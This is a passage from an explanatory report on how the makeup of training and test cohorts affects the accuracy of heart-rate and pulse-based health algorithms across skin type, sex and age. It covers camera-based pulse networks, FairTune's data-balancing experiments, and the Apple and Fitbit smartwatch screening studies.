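| I–II | 4.2 / 5.1 bpm | 3.6 / 5.6 bpm |
| III–IV | 5.7 / 5.5 bpm | 4.6 / 2.0 bpm |
| V–VI | 4.1 / 4.6 bpm | 11.3 / 7.5 bpm |

Training on skin types V and VI instead of I and II reduced the error on the darker test set by only 0.2 bpm for TS-CAN and 0.5 bpm for PhysNet, but increased the error on the lighter set by 7.7 and 1.9 bpm. The third network had its largest percentage error on the darker set after training on the darkest skin. The cohort's composition clearly affected the results, but the benefit for darker skin was small and inconsistent. With only 23 people in each training set, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

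Other researchers have changed the apparent skin tone in the training videos instead of recruiting more people. Ba, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming Difficulty in Obtaining Dark-skinned Subjects for Remote-PPG by Synthetic Augmentation*, used software to darken the faces in videos of light-skinned people while preserving the pulse. Adding these videos to the training data reduced the same network's error from 6.9 to 5.0 bpm for types V and VI, and from 3.4 to 2.4 bpm for types I and II. Both groups improved by roughly 30%, so the error for the darker group remained about twice as large. The extra videos may have helped mainly by making the training data more varied.

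*PhysFlow* (2024) describes a similar method that reduced error by 1 to 5 bpm for skin types V and VI, depending on the network. These results make it plausible that more training data from people with dark skin would help. They are weaker evidence about the effect of recruiting more people with dark skin, because a darkened video may not reproduce how faint the pulse is in real dark skin.

Recruiting more people with dark skin for the test cohort had a clearer benefit. The darkest group had 37 people, which let the team measure a gap of 2.75 points and a large shortfall in readings. A cohort of 101 people with the same proportion of type VI skin as the 2020 analysis would have included about three people with that skin type.

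Google has made its video dataset and a small version of the model available to qualified researchers for non-commercial use. Other teams could use the videos to test how the make-up of the training cohort affects a network.

### Causes and remedies

The PHRM team attribute the low success rate mainly to the weaker pulse signal in darker skin. Incandescent bulbs make the problem worse because they produce little green light, which blood absorbs well. A few participants also had large errors because they talked or moved their heads.

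The simplest remedy the team propose is to try again when the signal is weak. To match the lightest group's 134 valid readings a day, a person with a success rate of 25% would need 536 clips instead of 231. The extra clips would use more battery power and would help less if the cause, such as poor lighting, persisted. The team also suggest adjusting the camera's exposure, improving video stabilisation and using the phone's motion sensor to choose moments when the user is still.

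Adding a second kind of sensor might reduce the dependence on light. *CardiacMamba* (2026) describes a network that combines face video with radar, which detects the tiny chest movements caused by the heartbeat. In a dataset of 91 people, the difference in MAE between light and dark skin was 5.0 bpm for CHROM, a video-only method, and 0.3 bpm for the combined system. Only 14 participants had dark skin, but the result suggests that adding radar could narrow a gap that more diverse training data might not close.

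## Fine-tuning a pulse-signal model: does balancing the data close the gap?

If an algorithm works badly for a group because few of its members were in the training cohort, engineers can recruit more of them, as Google did for its camera system. A cheaper option is to give the group's existing recordings more weight. In *FairTune*, Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025) tried this and two related methods on a model that estimates heart rate from PPG. The difference in error between men and women grew more often than it shrank. The errors were also so large that the gap may have had little to do with who was in the training data.

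### How a small group loses influence

Engineers train a model by adjusting its internal settings to reduce its average loss, a measure of error, over all the training data. If p_g is the share of the data that comes from group g, and L_g is the model's loss for that group, then

average loss = Σ p_g × L_g

Suppose an adjustment lowers the error by 1 bpm for most people but raises it by 6 bpm for a group that supplies 10% of the data. The average changes by

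0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 6 = −0.3 bpm

Training keeps the adjustment because it lowers the average error. If the group supplied half the data, the same adjustment would raise the average error by 2.5 bpm, and training would reject it. Training rejects the adjustment once the group's share exceeds one seventh, or about 14%.

This conflict arises only if a setting that suits one group worsens results for the other. A flexible model may learn to handle both kinds of signal, and a method that finds the pulse in one group may work equally well in the other.

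### Too little data, too simple a model or too much noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

- Variance is the error that comes from having too few examples. If engineers retrained the model on different volunteers, its predictions would change.
- Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error that remains because the model is too simple to fit the group, however many examples it has.
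- Noise is the error that no model could avoid with the available measurements, for example when the pulse is too faint to detect.

The formula applies to the mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and true values) and, with small changes, to yes-or-no predictions. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. More data from the group with the larger error reduces its variance, and a more flexible model reduces its bias. Neither reduces noise, which requires a better sensor, brighter light or a second kind of measurement.

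To find out how much more data would help, engineers can train the model on cohorts of increasing size and plot each group's error. Chen, Johansson and Sontag found that such learning curves usually fit the form

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the amount of training data from the group, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is the floor it approaches. Suppose α is 1,000 and β is 1 for both groups, but the floor is 9 for group A and 36 for group B, whose signal is noisier:

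| People in training (A and B) | Squared error, A | Squared error, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 20 | 14 | 86 | 72 |
| 200 and 200 | 14 | 41 | 27 |
| Unlimited | 9 | 36 | 27 |

Recruiting ten times as many people from group B removes more than half of the gap. No amount of recruitment removes the rest.

When Chen, Johansson and Sontag predicted people's incomes from US census records, the model missed high earners more often among women than among men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced this gap by 40%, but fitted curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

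They also predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3% of the total, compared with 71% for White patients. In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group made the predictions worse for every group, because the models could no longer learn from patients in other groups.

A benchmark of intensive-care pulse signals, *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram* (2026), reports similar results. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its model scored 0.95 for women and 0.96 for men at detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Scores ranged from 0.95 to 0.98 across white, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. For atrial flutter, a related rhythm, the model scored 0.74 for white patients and 0.93 for Black patients, so it did worse on the larger group. The researchers had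 to combine some other ethnic groups because they had only one or two members each.

### A model from intensive care

FairTune starts from a foundation model, a model trained once on a very large dataset and then adapted to particular tasks. In *GPT-PPG*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained it on 2.6 million hours of recordings from more than 24,100 intensive-care patients at UCSF. They cut the signal into 30-second strips and trained the model to predict each second from the seconds before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. This pretraining needs no heart-rate measurements.

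They also rescaled every strip so that its lowest point was 0 and its highest was 1. This makes a faint pulse fill the same range as a strong one, but it magnifies the noise as much as the pulse, so it cannot help a group whose pulse is harder to tell from noise.

Engineers fine-tune the model to estimate heart rate by training it further on a smaller dataset with known heart rates. Panchumarthi and colleagues used three datasets: PPG-DaLiA, recorded at the wrist during daily activities; BUT-PPG, recorded with smartphone cameras; and MIMIC, recorded by monitors in intensive care. Women supplied 54% of the recordings in PPG-DaLiA, 51% in BUT-PPG and 62% in MIMIC. The team fine-tuned the model on one dataset and tested it on another, in all six combinations. This imitates how a hospital or company commonly adapts a model with the data it has, then uses it on different people and devices.

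### Three ways to correct the balance

Inverse-frequency weighting gives each recording a weight that depends on how common its group is:

w = 1 / (2 × f)

Here f is the group's share of the training data, and 2 is the number of groups. In the hospital data, each woman's recording gets a weight of 0.80 and each man's gets 1.33. The training software draws recordings at random in proportion to these weights, so each sex supplies about half of the draws. This repeats the men's recordings more often but adds no new men, so the method can correct a group's lack of influence but not a lack of variety among its members.

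Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) aims to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max(L_men, L_women)

FairTune approximates this by drawing more recordings from the group with the higher loss. It first rescales the losses, then calculates a weight for each group:

rescaled loss = (L_g − lowest loss) / (highest loss − lowest loss)

w_g = 1 + η × rescaled loss

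The constant η sets the strength of the correction. If η is 1, the group with the higher loss supplies two thirds of the draws. The method is crude with only two groups, because the rescaled loss is always 0 for one and 1 for the other, so a gap of 0.1 bpm triggers the same correction as a gap of 7 bpm.

Adversarial debiasing adds a second network, trained to predict a person's sex from the main model's internal representation of the signal. Engineers train the main model to estimate heart rate while making sex harder to predict from that representation. In FairTune, this reduced a measure of the difference between the model's internal representations of men and women by only 0.5%, compared with 13% for inverse-frequency weighting.

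Successfully hiding a trait from a model could still do harm if the trait affects the signal. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) describes an attempt to predict Fitzpatrick type from the pulse signals of 823 people. The best method was right 55% of the time, which the guide treats as confirmation that the signal depends on skin tone. A model that discarded all information about skin tone might lose information it needs to process a fainter pulse signal.

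### The gap grew more often than it shrank

The table gives the difference in MAE between men and women for each combination, with the overall MAE in brackets, both in bpm. It covers the smallest version of the model, which the team treated as representative.

| Tuned on → tested on | No correction | Inverse-frequency weighting | Group DRO | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist → phone | 2.36 (19.2) | 1.30 (13.4) | 0.68 (15.5) | 0.70 (14.5) |
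| Wrist → hospital | 0.80 (24.7) | 1.06 (22.7) | 1.20 (22.5) | 1.16 (22.7) |
| Phone → wrist | 6.99 (17.6) | 6.86 (17.7) | 7.12 (18.2) | 7.15 (19.5) |
| Phone → hospital | 0.85 (24.7) | 0.86 (24.6) | 1.90 (20.1) | 0.89 (24.9) |
| Hospital → phone | 4.93 (18.7) | 3.76 (29.6) | 2.03 (37.0) | 4.85 (27.2) |
| Hospital → wrist | 6.75 (35.0) | 7.59 (25.2) | 7.33 (42.2) | 8.01 (36.5) |

In the figures Panchumarthi and colleagues report, the fairness gap shrank in seven of the 18 comparisons and grew in 11, though several of the changes were tiny. They nevertheless write that the three methods "consistently reduced fairness gaps" across all the combinations.

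The clearest success came from tuning on the wrist data and testing on the phone data, where all three methods narrowed the gap and reduced the error for both sexes. But the size of the original gap is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.23 to 4.95 bpm.

When the model was tuned on the hospital data and tested on the phone data, Group DRO reduced the gap between men and women from 4.93 to 2.03 bpm, but both groups' results got worse. The error rose from 16 to 36 bpm for men and from 21 to 38 bpm for women. Researchers call this levelling down, as in the title of *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022).

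The gap can also widen when results improve for both sexes. When the team tuned on the phone data and tested on the hospital data, group DRO reduced the error by 5.3 bpm for men and 4.2 bpm for women, so the gap more than doubled. Both sexes did better in six of the 11 comparisons in which the gap grew, and both did worse in three of the seven in which it shrank. The gap is therefore a poor measure of success unless researchers also report each group's error.

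The team also tested larger versions of the model. Between the smallest version (19 million adjustable settings) and the largest (1 billion), the gap grew in three combinations and shrank in the other three, although the team concluded that size consistently made the disparities worse.

### A model that may have ignored the pulse

The overall errors in the table range from about 13 to 42 bpm. The four consumer watches that Kostrna and colleagues tested had average errors of 2.5 to 3.9 bpm, with no significant difference between men and women. FairTune's transfer results are therefore evidence of how a model performs when engineers move it between unlike datasets, but we can infer little from them about watches on sale.

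Panchumarthi and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced the error by up to 80%, from 89.5 to 17.6 bpm in the wrist test. *Deep PPG* (Reiss, Indlekofer and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the wrist dataset, gives its average heart rate as 89.4 bpm. The untuned model's error was almost equal to that average, so its outputs were apparently close to zero. Nobody had yet trained it to produce a heart rate, and almost any tuning would have reduced its error.

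Reiss and colleagues also published the number of heart rates in each 20 bpm band. Based on those counts, a program that ignored the signal and always output 77 bpm would be wrong by about 20 bpm on average, and one that always output 85 bpm would be wrong by about 19 bpm. The model tuned on phone data was barely better, with an error of 17.6 bpm.

The phone data may explain why. *Brno University of Technology Smartphone PPG Database (BUT PPG)* (2024), by Nemcova, Smisek and colleagues, describes 3,888 ten-second recordings, about half of them made by holding the phone's front camera against the ear. The team's *Extension of the PhysioNet Brno University of Technology Smartphone PPG Database* (2024) covers 3,840 of the recordings and rates 79% of those as poor quality. For these, most of the experts who examined the signal could not estimate heart rate to within 5 bpm. The database describes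 such signals as unsuitable for any analysis, but FairTune seems to have used all the recordings, since its sample counts add up to 3,888.

When a signal carries little information, a model trained to minimise average error does best by predicting a value near the middle of its training data. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) reports this pattern in a different model trained on the wrist dataset, where the average training heart rate was 78 bpm. The model's readings were 20.9 bpm too low when people climbed stairs, where the true rate was 117 bpm, and 6.7 bpm too high when they sat, where it was 56 bpm.

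### Why men did worse on the wrist

The largest uncorrected gap, 6.99 bpm, appeared when the team tuned the model on phone data and tested it on wrist data. The error was 21.4 bpm for men and 14.4 bpm for women. Men supplied 49% of the phone recordings, so under-representation is very unlikely to be the cause. Inverse-frequency weighting therefore treated the two groups almost equally, with weights of 1.02 for men's recordings and 0.98 for women's, and the gap fell by only 0.13 bpm.

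A more likely explanation is that the men's heart rates varied more in the wrist data. If the model usually answered with something near the middle of the range, it would be further off for the group with the wider range. On a bell curve, the average distance from the middle is about 0.59 times the width of the middle half of the values, which gives:

| | Middle half of heart rates | Expected error of a fixed answer | Model's actual error |
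|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 73.3–96.8 bpm | 13.9 bpm | 14.4 bpm |
| Men | 73.4–110.2 bpm | 21.8 bpm | 21.4 bpm |

The match is closer than one should expect from such a rough calculation, because the men's heart rates clearly do not follow a bell curve. The explanation is also inferred from summary figures, and FairTune did not test it. But it fits the wrist-test result after tuning on the hospital data. Men supplied only 38% of the hospital recordings, yet the gap was 6.75 bpm, almost the same as before. It also fits the hospital test, where women had a slightly wider range of heart rates and larger errors, by 0.80 or 0.85 bpm depending on the tuning dataset. The exception is tuning on hospital data and testing on phone data, where women had larger errors despite a narrower range of heart rates.

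The wrist gap could even come from two people. The dataset has only 15 participants, seven of them men. Two participants had average heart rates of 126 and 119 bpm, while the others' averages ranged from 71 to 103. The article does not give their sexes. If both were men, a fixed answer of 85 bpm would be wrong by about 41 and 34 bpm for them. If the other five men had errors of 14 bpm, like the women, the men's average would be

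(5 × 14 + 41 + 34) / 7 ≈ 20.7 bpm

That is close to the actual figure of 21.4. FairTune gives a 95% confidence interval of 6.86 to 7.12 bpm for this gap. The interval is far too narrow to reflect differences between 15 people and probably reflects variation between training runs. In the tests by Reiss and colleagues, errors varied between people with a standard deviation of 4.2 bpm, so a comparison of seven men with eight women would have a margin of error of about ±4 bpm.

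### Training and testing on the same dataset

FairTune's appendix gives results for models tuned and tested on the same dataset. These are a better test of balancing because the errors are much smaller and the device does not change. The error was larger for men in all three datasets.

| Dataset | Women's share of recordings | Overall MAE | Gap, no correction | Gap, inverse-frequency weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
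| Wrist | 54% | 4.3 bpm | 0.49 bpm | 0.30 bpm |
| Phone | 51% | 9.9 bpm | 3.15 bpm | 3.13 bpm |
| Hospital | 62% | 9.8 bpm | 2.62 bpm | 2.68 bpm |

The wrist gap fell from about 7 bpm to 0.5 once the model could track the pulse, which suggests that most of the larger gap came from poor estimates and a wide range of heart rates. Only the hospital data had a marked imbalance. Men were the smaller group there and the model was less accurate for them, but giving each sex equal weight left the gap unchanged. In the terms of Chen, Johansson and Sontag, the men may have had noisier signals, or there may have been too little variety among them, which repeating the same recordings cannot fix.

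Group DRO reduced the gap between men's and women's error in the phone data from 3.15 to 0.18 bpm. Most of the reduction came from the women's error rising by 2.4 bpm, while the men's fell by 0.6 bpm.

FairTune's wrist error of 4.3 bpm may be unrealistically low. Reiss and colleagues reported an error of 7.65 bpm on the same dataset, even though their network also used motion data. They tested each person with a model trained on the other 14. If the same people appeared in both FairTune's training and test sets, its low error could reflect the flaw that Potail and colleagues describe in blood-pressure algorithms.

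### Who is in the public datasets

FairTune compared only men and women. It could not have balanced the phone and wrist data across the full range of skin types, because all 15 people in the wrist dataset and at least 38 of the 50 in the phone dataset had types II to IV. Weighting cannot make up for an absent group, because the group's share f is zero and the formula for w would divide by zero.

Balancing the data also helps little when a group has only one member. If one of 15 participants had type VI skin, weighting that group equally with everyone else would give that person's recordings as much influence as those of the other 14 people combined. The model might then learn patterns specific to that person's wrist.

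Many public PPG datasets are small enough for this to be a problem. When Reiss and colleagues published their dataset, they surveyed five other wrist datasets and gave the participants' ages but no skin types. *Inferring ECG Waveforms from PPG Signals with a Modified U-Net Neural Network* reports the number of women and men in one of the five, WESAD.

| Dataset | Recording | People | Ages | Fitzpatrick types |
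|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG-DaLiA | Wrist, daily activities | 15 (8 women, 7 men) | 21–55 | II–IV |
| WESAD | Wrist, mostly seated | 15 (3 women, 12 men) | 24–35 | Not listed |
| IEEE training set | Wrist, treadmill | 12 | 18–35 | Not listed |
| IEEE test set | Wrist, arm exercises and boxing | 8 | 19–58 | Not listed |
| PPG_Motion | Wrist, treadmill and exercise bike | 8 | 22–32 | Not listed |
| PPG_Bruce | Wrist, treadmill | 24 (14 women, 10 men) | Mean 27 | Not listed |
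| BUT-PPG | Phone, finger or ear | 50 (25 women, 25 men) | 19–76 | II–IV (38 people) |

The two IEEE datasets come from a 2015 engineering competition and were the most widely used in 2019, according to Reiss and colleagues. Together they contain less than two hours of recordings from 20 people. PPG-DaLiA has 36 hours, but all its participants were employees or students at one research centre, and the team excluded anyone with cardiovascular disease. Reiss and colleagues acknowledged that PPG-DaLiA lacked older people, heart patients and people with type V or VI skin.

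Other datasets have similar limits. The *Pulse Transit Time PPG Dataset* contains finger recordings of 22 healthy people with a mean age of 28.5, six of them women. In *A multiwavelength photoplethysmography dataset with blood pressure and heart rate reference measurements*, Leogrande, Botrugno and colleagues state that all their participants had light skin and the same ethnic background.

Larger collections exist. *Vital Videos* (Toye, 2023) describes face videos and pulse recordings of 850 people of all ages, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. It includes every skin colour, though not in equal numbers. *PPG-Distill* (2025) lists several foundation models trained on huge hospital datasets, and one that Apple trained on data from more than 140,000 watch users but has not released. Hospital datasets can supply recordings of older people, but the patients are at rest, often with a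 sensor on the finger, so the datasets contain little data from a moving wrist.

A systematic review may soon give a fuller account of open PPG datasets. Penmetcha, Rambabu and colleagues published its protocol, *Evaluating Diversity in Open Photoplethysmography Datasets*, in October 2025. Their search had found 1,198 articles, and 464 remained after they screened the abstracts. They expected to finish by September 2025, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

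The protocol cites *Demographic reporting in biosignal datasets*, in which Jiang, Ashar and colleagues analysed PhysioNet, a large public repository of medical signals. Fewer than 7% of its datasets gave age, sex, race and ethnicity. Penmetcha and colleagues plan to count how many PPG datasets record such traits, as well as skin tone and BMI, but not to analyse the recorded values. Their review will therefore show how many datasets report skin tone, but not how many people with type VI skin are in them.

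## Screening by smartwatch: cohorts made up of device owners

Some watches monitor the pulse in the background and alert the wearer to signs of disease, which is a form of mass screening. Most studies of heart-rate accuracy test a few dozen people, but Apple and Fitbit each recruited more than 400,000 to test alerts for an irregular pulse. These volunteers had to own the device already, so even a cohort this large can include few of the people most likely to be ill.

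### Two heart studies with 875,000 people

Both studies looked for atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. AF can come and go without symptoms, so many people don't know they have it.

Stanford Medicine researchers led the Apple Heart Study, which Apple sponsored and which began in November 2017 (Stanford Medicine, 2019). The *2021 ISHNE/ HRS/ EHRA/ APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021) describes it as a "bring your own device" study. People who owned a compatible iPhone and Apple Watch downloaded an app that checked their eligibility and obtained their consent. The study enrolled 419,297 people in eight months.

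Fitbit planned to recruit 200,000 to 250,000 device owners (Muoio, *Fitbit launches large-scale consumer health study to detect a-fib*) but ended up with 455,699. It invited owners of ten models by email, through its app and on social media between May and October 2020 (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022, *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices*).

In both studies, people whose watch detected an irregular pulse received a notification and could talk to a doctor by video. They then got an ECG patch in the post to wear for up to a week. The table combines the Fitbit article's figures with Apple figures from *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* and the Journal for Clinical Studies.

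| | Apple | Fitbit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 419,297 | 455,699 |
| Age | Mean 41 | Median 47 |
| Women | 42% | 71% |
| White | 68% | 73% |
| Received a notification | 2,161 (0.52%) | 4,728 (1.0%) |
| Received a notification, aged 65 or over | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Returned a usable patch | 450 | 1,057 |
| AF found on the patch | 153 (34%) | 340 (32%) |
| Second detection while wearing the patch | 86 | 225 |
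| AF on the patch at that moment | 72 (84%) | 221 (98%) |

The last percentage in each column is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Fitbit's was higher, perhaps because its algorithm requires at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm, while Apple's requires five irregular one-minute recordings out of six within 48 hours. The participants also differed, so the two figures are not a fair comparison of the devices.

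Both companies recruited American adults without known AF, but one study enrolled mostly men and the other mostly women. The makeup of each cohort probably depends on who buys the brand and who responds to the invitation.

### Few older people at the end

Only 21% of the people notified in the Apple study and 22% in the Fitbit study returned a usable patch. Each step reduced the evidence about older people, who have the most to gain from screening.

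People aged 65 or over made up 12% of the Fitbit cohort, or about 55,000 people, and 2,070 of them received a notification. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Technologies for the Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* gives the ages of the 1,057 people with usable patches. Roughly 450 were 65 or over and 100 were 75 or over, but these counts are approximate because the published age bands add up to 103%. The predictive value for people aged 65 or over was 97.0% (95% confidence interval 91.4% to 99.4%). The width of the interval implies that this estimate was based on about 100 people.

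That is still enough for a fairly precise result. Apple had less data. MobiHealthNews' *Apple Heart Study results* reports that the study missed its goals of 500,000 participants in total and 75,000 aged 65 or over.

For a racial minority, the numbers can become too small to use. If a group made up 8% of Apple's participants at every stage, it would have more than 33,000 people at the start but only seven of the 86 in the final calculation. Even if all seven alerts were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the predictive value would run from 59% to 100%.

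The real share could be smaller, because follow-up also differed by race. A secondary analysis of the Apple data found that, after adjustment for demographics and other illnesses, Black, Hispanic and Asian people who received a notification were less likely than White people to complete the first video visit (odds ratios 0.61, 0.62 and 0.40). If half of the White participants completed the visit, these ratios would mean that about 38% of Black and Hispanic participants and 29% of Asian participants did. Among those who completed it, the groups did not differ significantly in returning the patch, so the loss came mainly at the first contact with a doctor. In the Fitbit study, too, people who started a visit were slightly younger and slightly more likely to be White than those who did not.

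### Why age matters even with a perfect sensor

Suppose a watch's light sensor recorded every heartbeat perfectly on every wrist. Age would still affect the results, because AF is much more common in older people. The positive predictive value (PPV) depends on three quantities:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who get an alert. Specificity is the share of people without it who do not get one. Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the disease.

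In this invented example, a watch has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99% at every age. It screens 100,000 younger people, of whom 0.5% have AF, and 100,000 older people, of whom 5% do.

| | 0.5% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with AF | 500 | 5,000 |
| Correct alerts | 350 | 3,500 |
| False alerts | 995 | 950 |
| Positive predictive value | 26% | 79% |
| Missed cases | 150 | 1,500 |

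An alert is probably false for a younger person and probably correct for an older one, but the watch also misses ten times as many cases in the older group. The 5% figure is realistic for people at high risk. *Smartphone and wearable detected atrial arrhythmias in Older Adults* lists two studies that selected people with additional risk factors. One found AF in 5.3% of 434 people with a mean age of 80, using patches worn for two weeks, and the other found it in 2.7% of 942 people with a mean age of 79.

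A pooled result therefore depends on the mix of ages. If 12% of the people screened belong to the older group, as in the Fitbit cohort, the watch in the example has an overall PPV of 42%. If half do, the PPV is 66%. A company could raise the PPV just by recruiting older volunteers.

Even with a perfect recording of the pulse, the algorithm would make some errors. It infers AF from irregular timing, and other irregular rhythms, which also become more common with age, can look similar. Specificity may therefore be lower in older people even when the sensor works equally well for everyone.

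### What the measured predictive values mean

Neither study found a higher PPV in older people, although the formula predicts one. In Apple's study, PPV was 78% at age 65 or over, compared with 84% overall. In Fitbit's, it was 97%, compared with 98%.

This is probably because both teams calculated predictive value only among patch wearers who had already received one notification, which raised the prevalence of AF at every age. Apple's patches detected AF in 34% of all wearers and 35% of those aged 65 or over. With prevalence so similar, predictive value should no longer be higher in the older group.

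Lubitz and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may also make the published values higher than the PPV of a first alert in the general population. Their patch data gave a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 98.4%. At the 32% prevalence among patch wearers, these give a PPV of 95%, but at a prevalence of 1% they give only 30%. The 30% figure is too low, because a specificity of 98.4% would mean false alerts for 1.6% of people in a single week, whereas only 1% of the whole cohort received any notification in about four months.

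About a third of the patches in each study showed AF, which gives another estimate of how often a first alert is correct. This is likely to be an underestimate because AF can be absent during the week of the patch, as Mintu Turakhia, one of the Apple study's leaders, said in a statement that MobiHealthNews quoted. The PPV of a first Fitbit alert is therefore probably between 32% and 98%, a wide range for a study of almost half a million people.

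### Missed cases and lost readings

Predictive value does not account for people who have AF but never get an alert. Neither study sent patches to people who got no alert, so neither could measure sensitivity in its whole cohort. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* describes the sensitivity of smartwatches in different populations as unknown.

Fitbit's algorithm may have missed many cases of AF. In the final survey, 454 people who had received a notification reported a new diagnosis of AF, but so did 2,363 people who had not. Only 16% of the new diagnoses were in people whom the watch had alerted. People with notifications were less likely to answer the survey, but correcting for this raises the share only to about 23%. This evidence is weak because participants reported their own diagnoses and the researchers had no access to clinical records. Some of the people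 who were not notified may also have had AF only while they were moving, when the algorithm does not look for it.

Lost readings can cause missed cases too. Fitbit's software divides the pulse record into five-minute windows, each starting two and a half minutes after the previous one, and sends an alert after 11 irregular windows in a row. Suppose that one unusable window breaks the run, and that windows fail independently. For an episode of AF that lasts exactly 30 minutes, the chance of an alert is then

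chance of detection = (share of usable windows)^11

| Usable windows | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 90% | 31% |

Longer episodes give the software more chances to detect them. Among people with AF, the longest episode recorded by the patch lasted a median of seven hours, so the example exaggerates the loss for typical cases. It still shows why short episodes are easy to miss.

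Because the algorithm works only when the wearer is still, it had usable data for a median of eight hours a day, mostly during sleep. Three quarters of the first detections during patch wear came at night, so anyone who charges a watch overnight loses the best hours for detection. Yet 75 of the 340 people with confirmed AF (22%) had it only while awake.

The missing readings on darker skin in the study by Mulholland and colleagues suggest that a weak optical signal could have the same effect. Lubitz and colleagues compared positive predictive value by age, sex and a score of stroke risk, but not by race or skin type. Even a comparison by race or skin type might not reveal the problem, because if a watch found half as many cases in one group but its few alerts were all correct, the positive predictive value for that group would be 100%.

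### The case for very large cohorts

A small laboratory study could not have tested these alerts, because at Apple's notification rate of 0.52%, 30 participants would be expected to receive 0.16 notifications in total. Apple enrolled 419,297 participants and got only 86 second detections among those who had already received an alert.

Large studies also measure well how often a feature bothers people who don't need it. A false-alert rate that looks small in a laboratory could send hundreds of thousands of healthy people to doctors. The low notification rates in both studies are strong evidence that few users would get an alert over four months. In the Fitbit study, 0.25% of participants reported stress or anxiety from taking part, and no reported adverse event was serious.

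Participants wore their devices during ordinary life, for a median of 23 hours a day in the Fitbit study, which is more realistic than an hour on an exercise bike. Online recruitment also worked during the pandemic, when many laboratories were closed. In the Fitbit study, it reached more women and older people than earlier studies of this kind had.

Device owners are the right cohort for a company that plans to switch on a feature for its existing customers. They are less suitable when a health service wants to apply the results to people who don't own a watch. Lubitz and colleagues call for tests in more diverse groups, including people who may not be able to afford one. They also note that some volunteers may have joined because they were already worried about their heart, so the cohort may differ even from other owners.

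Researchers can instead recruit the people whom screening is meant to help. *Atrial Fibrillation and Cognitive Decline* describes EQUAL, a randomised trial in the Netherlands, which found more AF among older adults screened with Apple Watches than among those given usual care. With this comparison group, researchers can tell whether screening finds additional cases, which they could not do in either company's study.

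### Training the hypertension alert

Apple's alert for hypertension (high blood pressure) relies on subtler changes in the pulse wave. The FDA cleared it on 11 September 2025, and Apple expected it to notify about a million people within a year, according to *FDA clears Apple Watch algorithm for detecting hypertension* in Cardiovascular Business.

According to Apple's validation paper (2025), the watch analyses 60-second pulse recordings about every two hours while the wearer sits still. It gives each recording a risk score, averages the scores over 30 days and sends an alert if the average exceeds a threshold, but it never displays a blood-pressure reading.

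Apple trained the algorithm in two stages. It first trained a neural network to describe pulse waves, using recordings from more than 86,000 people but no blood-pressure data, according to its *510(k) Summary*, a document from the FDA clearance. It then trained simpler models to recognise hypertension, using a development set of more than 9,800 people who had also used a blood-pressure cuff at home.

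The recordings for the first stage came from the Apple Heart and Movement Study. In an early cohort of 82,809 people from that study, 74% were male, 72% were White and 62% had a college degree, and the mean age was 39 (HackerNoon's *What 82000 Apple Watch Wearers Are Teaching Scientists About Fitness and Health* reproduces the figures). Apple's validation paper gives no such breakdown for the 86,000. It does describe the people in the second stage, who were more varied:

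| | Labelled training set | Validation study, enrolled | Validation study, analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,216 | 2,229 | 1,863 |
| Older people | 23% (60 or over) | 14.4% (65 or over) | 15.4% (65 or over) |
| White | 51% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Black | 18% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| Asian | 21% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Fitzpatrick types V and VI | 13% | 15.1% | 12.2% |
| Hypertension | 33% | 27% | 31% |

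Women made up 54% of the labelled training set. The paper reports that they made up 43.1% of the people enrolled in the validation study and 54.5% of those analysed. The validation figures cannot both be right, because they would mean that about 961 women enrolled but about 1,015 were in the smaller group analysed.

The fall in the share of people with dark skin matters more. The percentages imply that about 337 people with type V or VI skin enrolled and 227 remained in the analysis, a loss of 33%. Among everyone else, the loss was about 14%. Apple excluded people who had too little watch data, too few cuff readings or major departures from the protocol, so a weak optical signal need not be the cause. The Japanese regulator's account of the same trial, PMDA's *Review Summary* (2026), lists 83 people whose blood pressure was known but who had too little data for the algorithm, and does not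 give their skin types. A weak signal could therefore explain anywhere from none to much of the extra loss among people with dark skin.

### Accuracy by age, sex, race and skin type

Participants in the validation study wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home. Hypertension meant an average of at least 130 mmHg for the upper reading or 80 mmHg for the lower one. The watch alerted 241 of the 585 people with hypertension (a sensitivity of 41.2%) and gave no alert to 1,179 of the 1,278 without it (a specificity of 92.3%). Both results exceeded Apple's preset goals, which PMDA gives as 30% and 90%. Sensitivity was 53.7% for the more severe stage 2 hypertension and 29.6% for stage 1.

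Apple reports its subgroup results as ratios. A sensitivity ratio of 0.69 for younger people means the watch was 31% less likely to detect hypertension in them than in older people, after adjustment for sex, BMI, race and blood pressure.

| Comparison | Sensitivity ratio (95% interval) | Specificity ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
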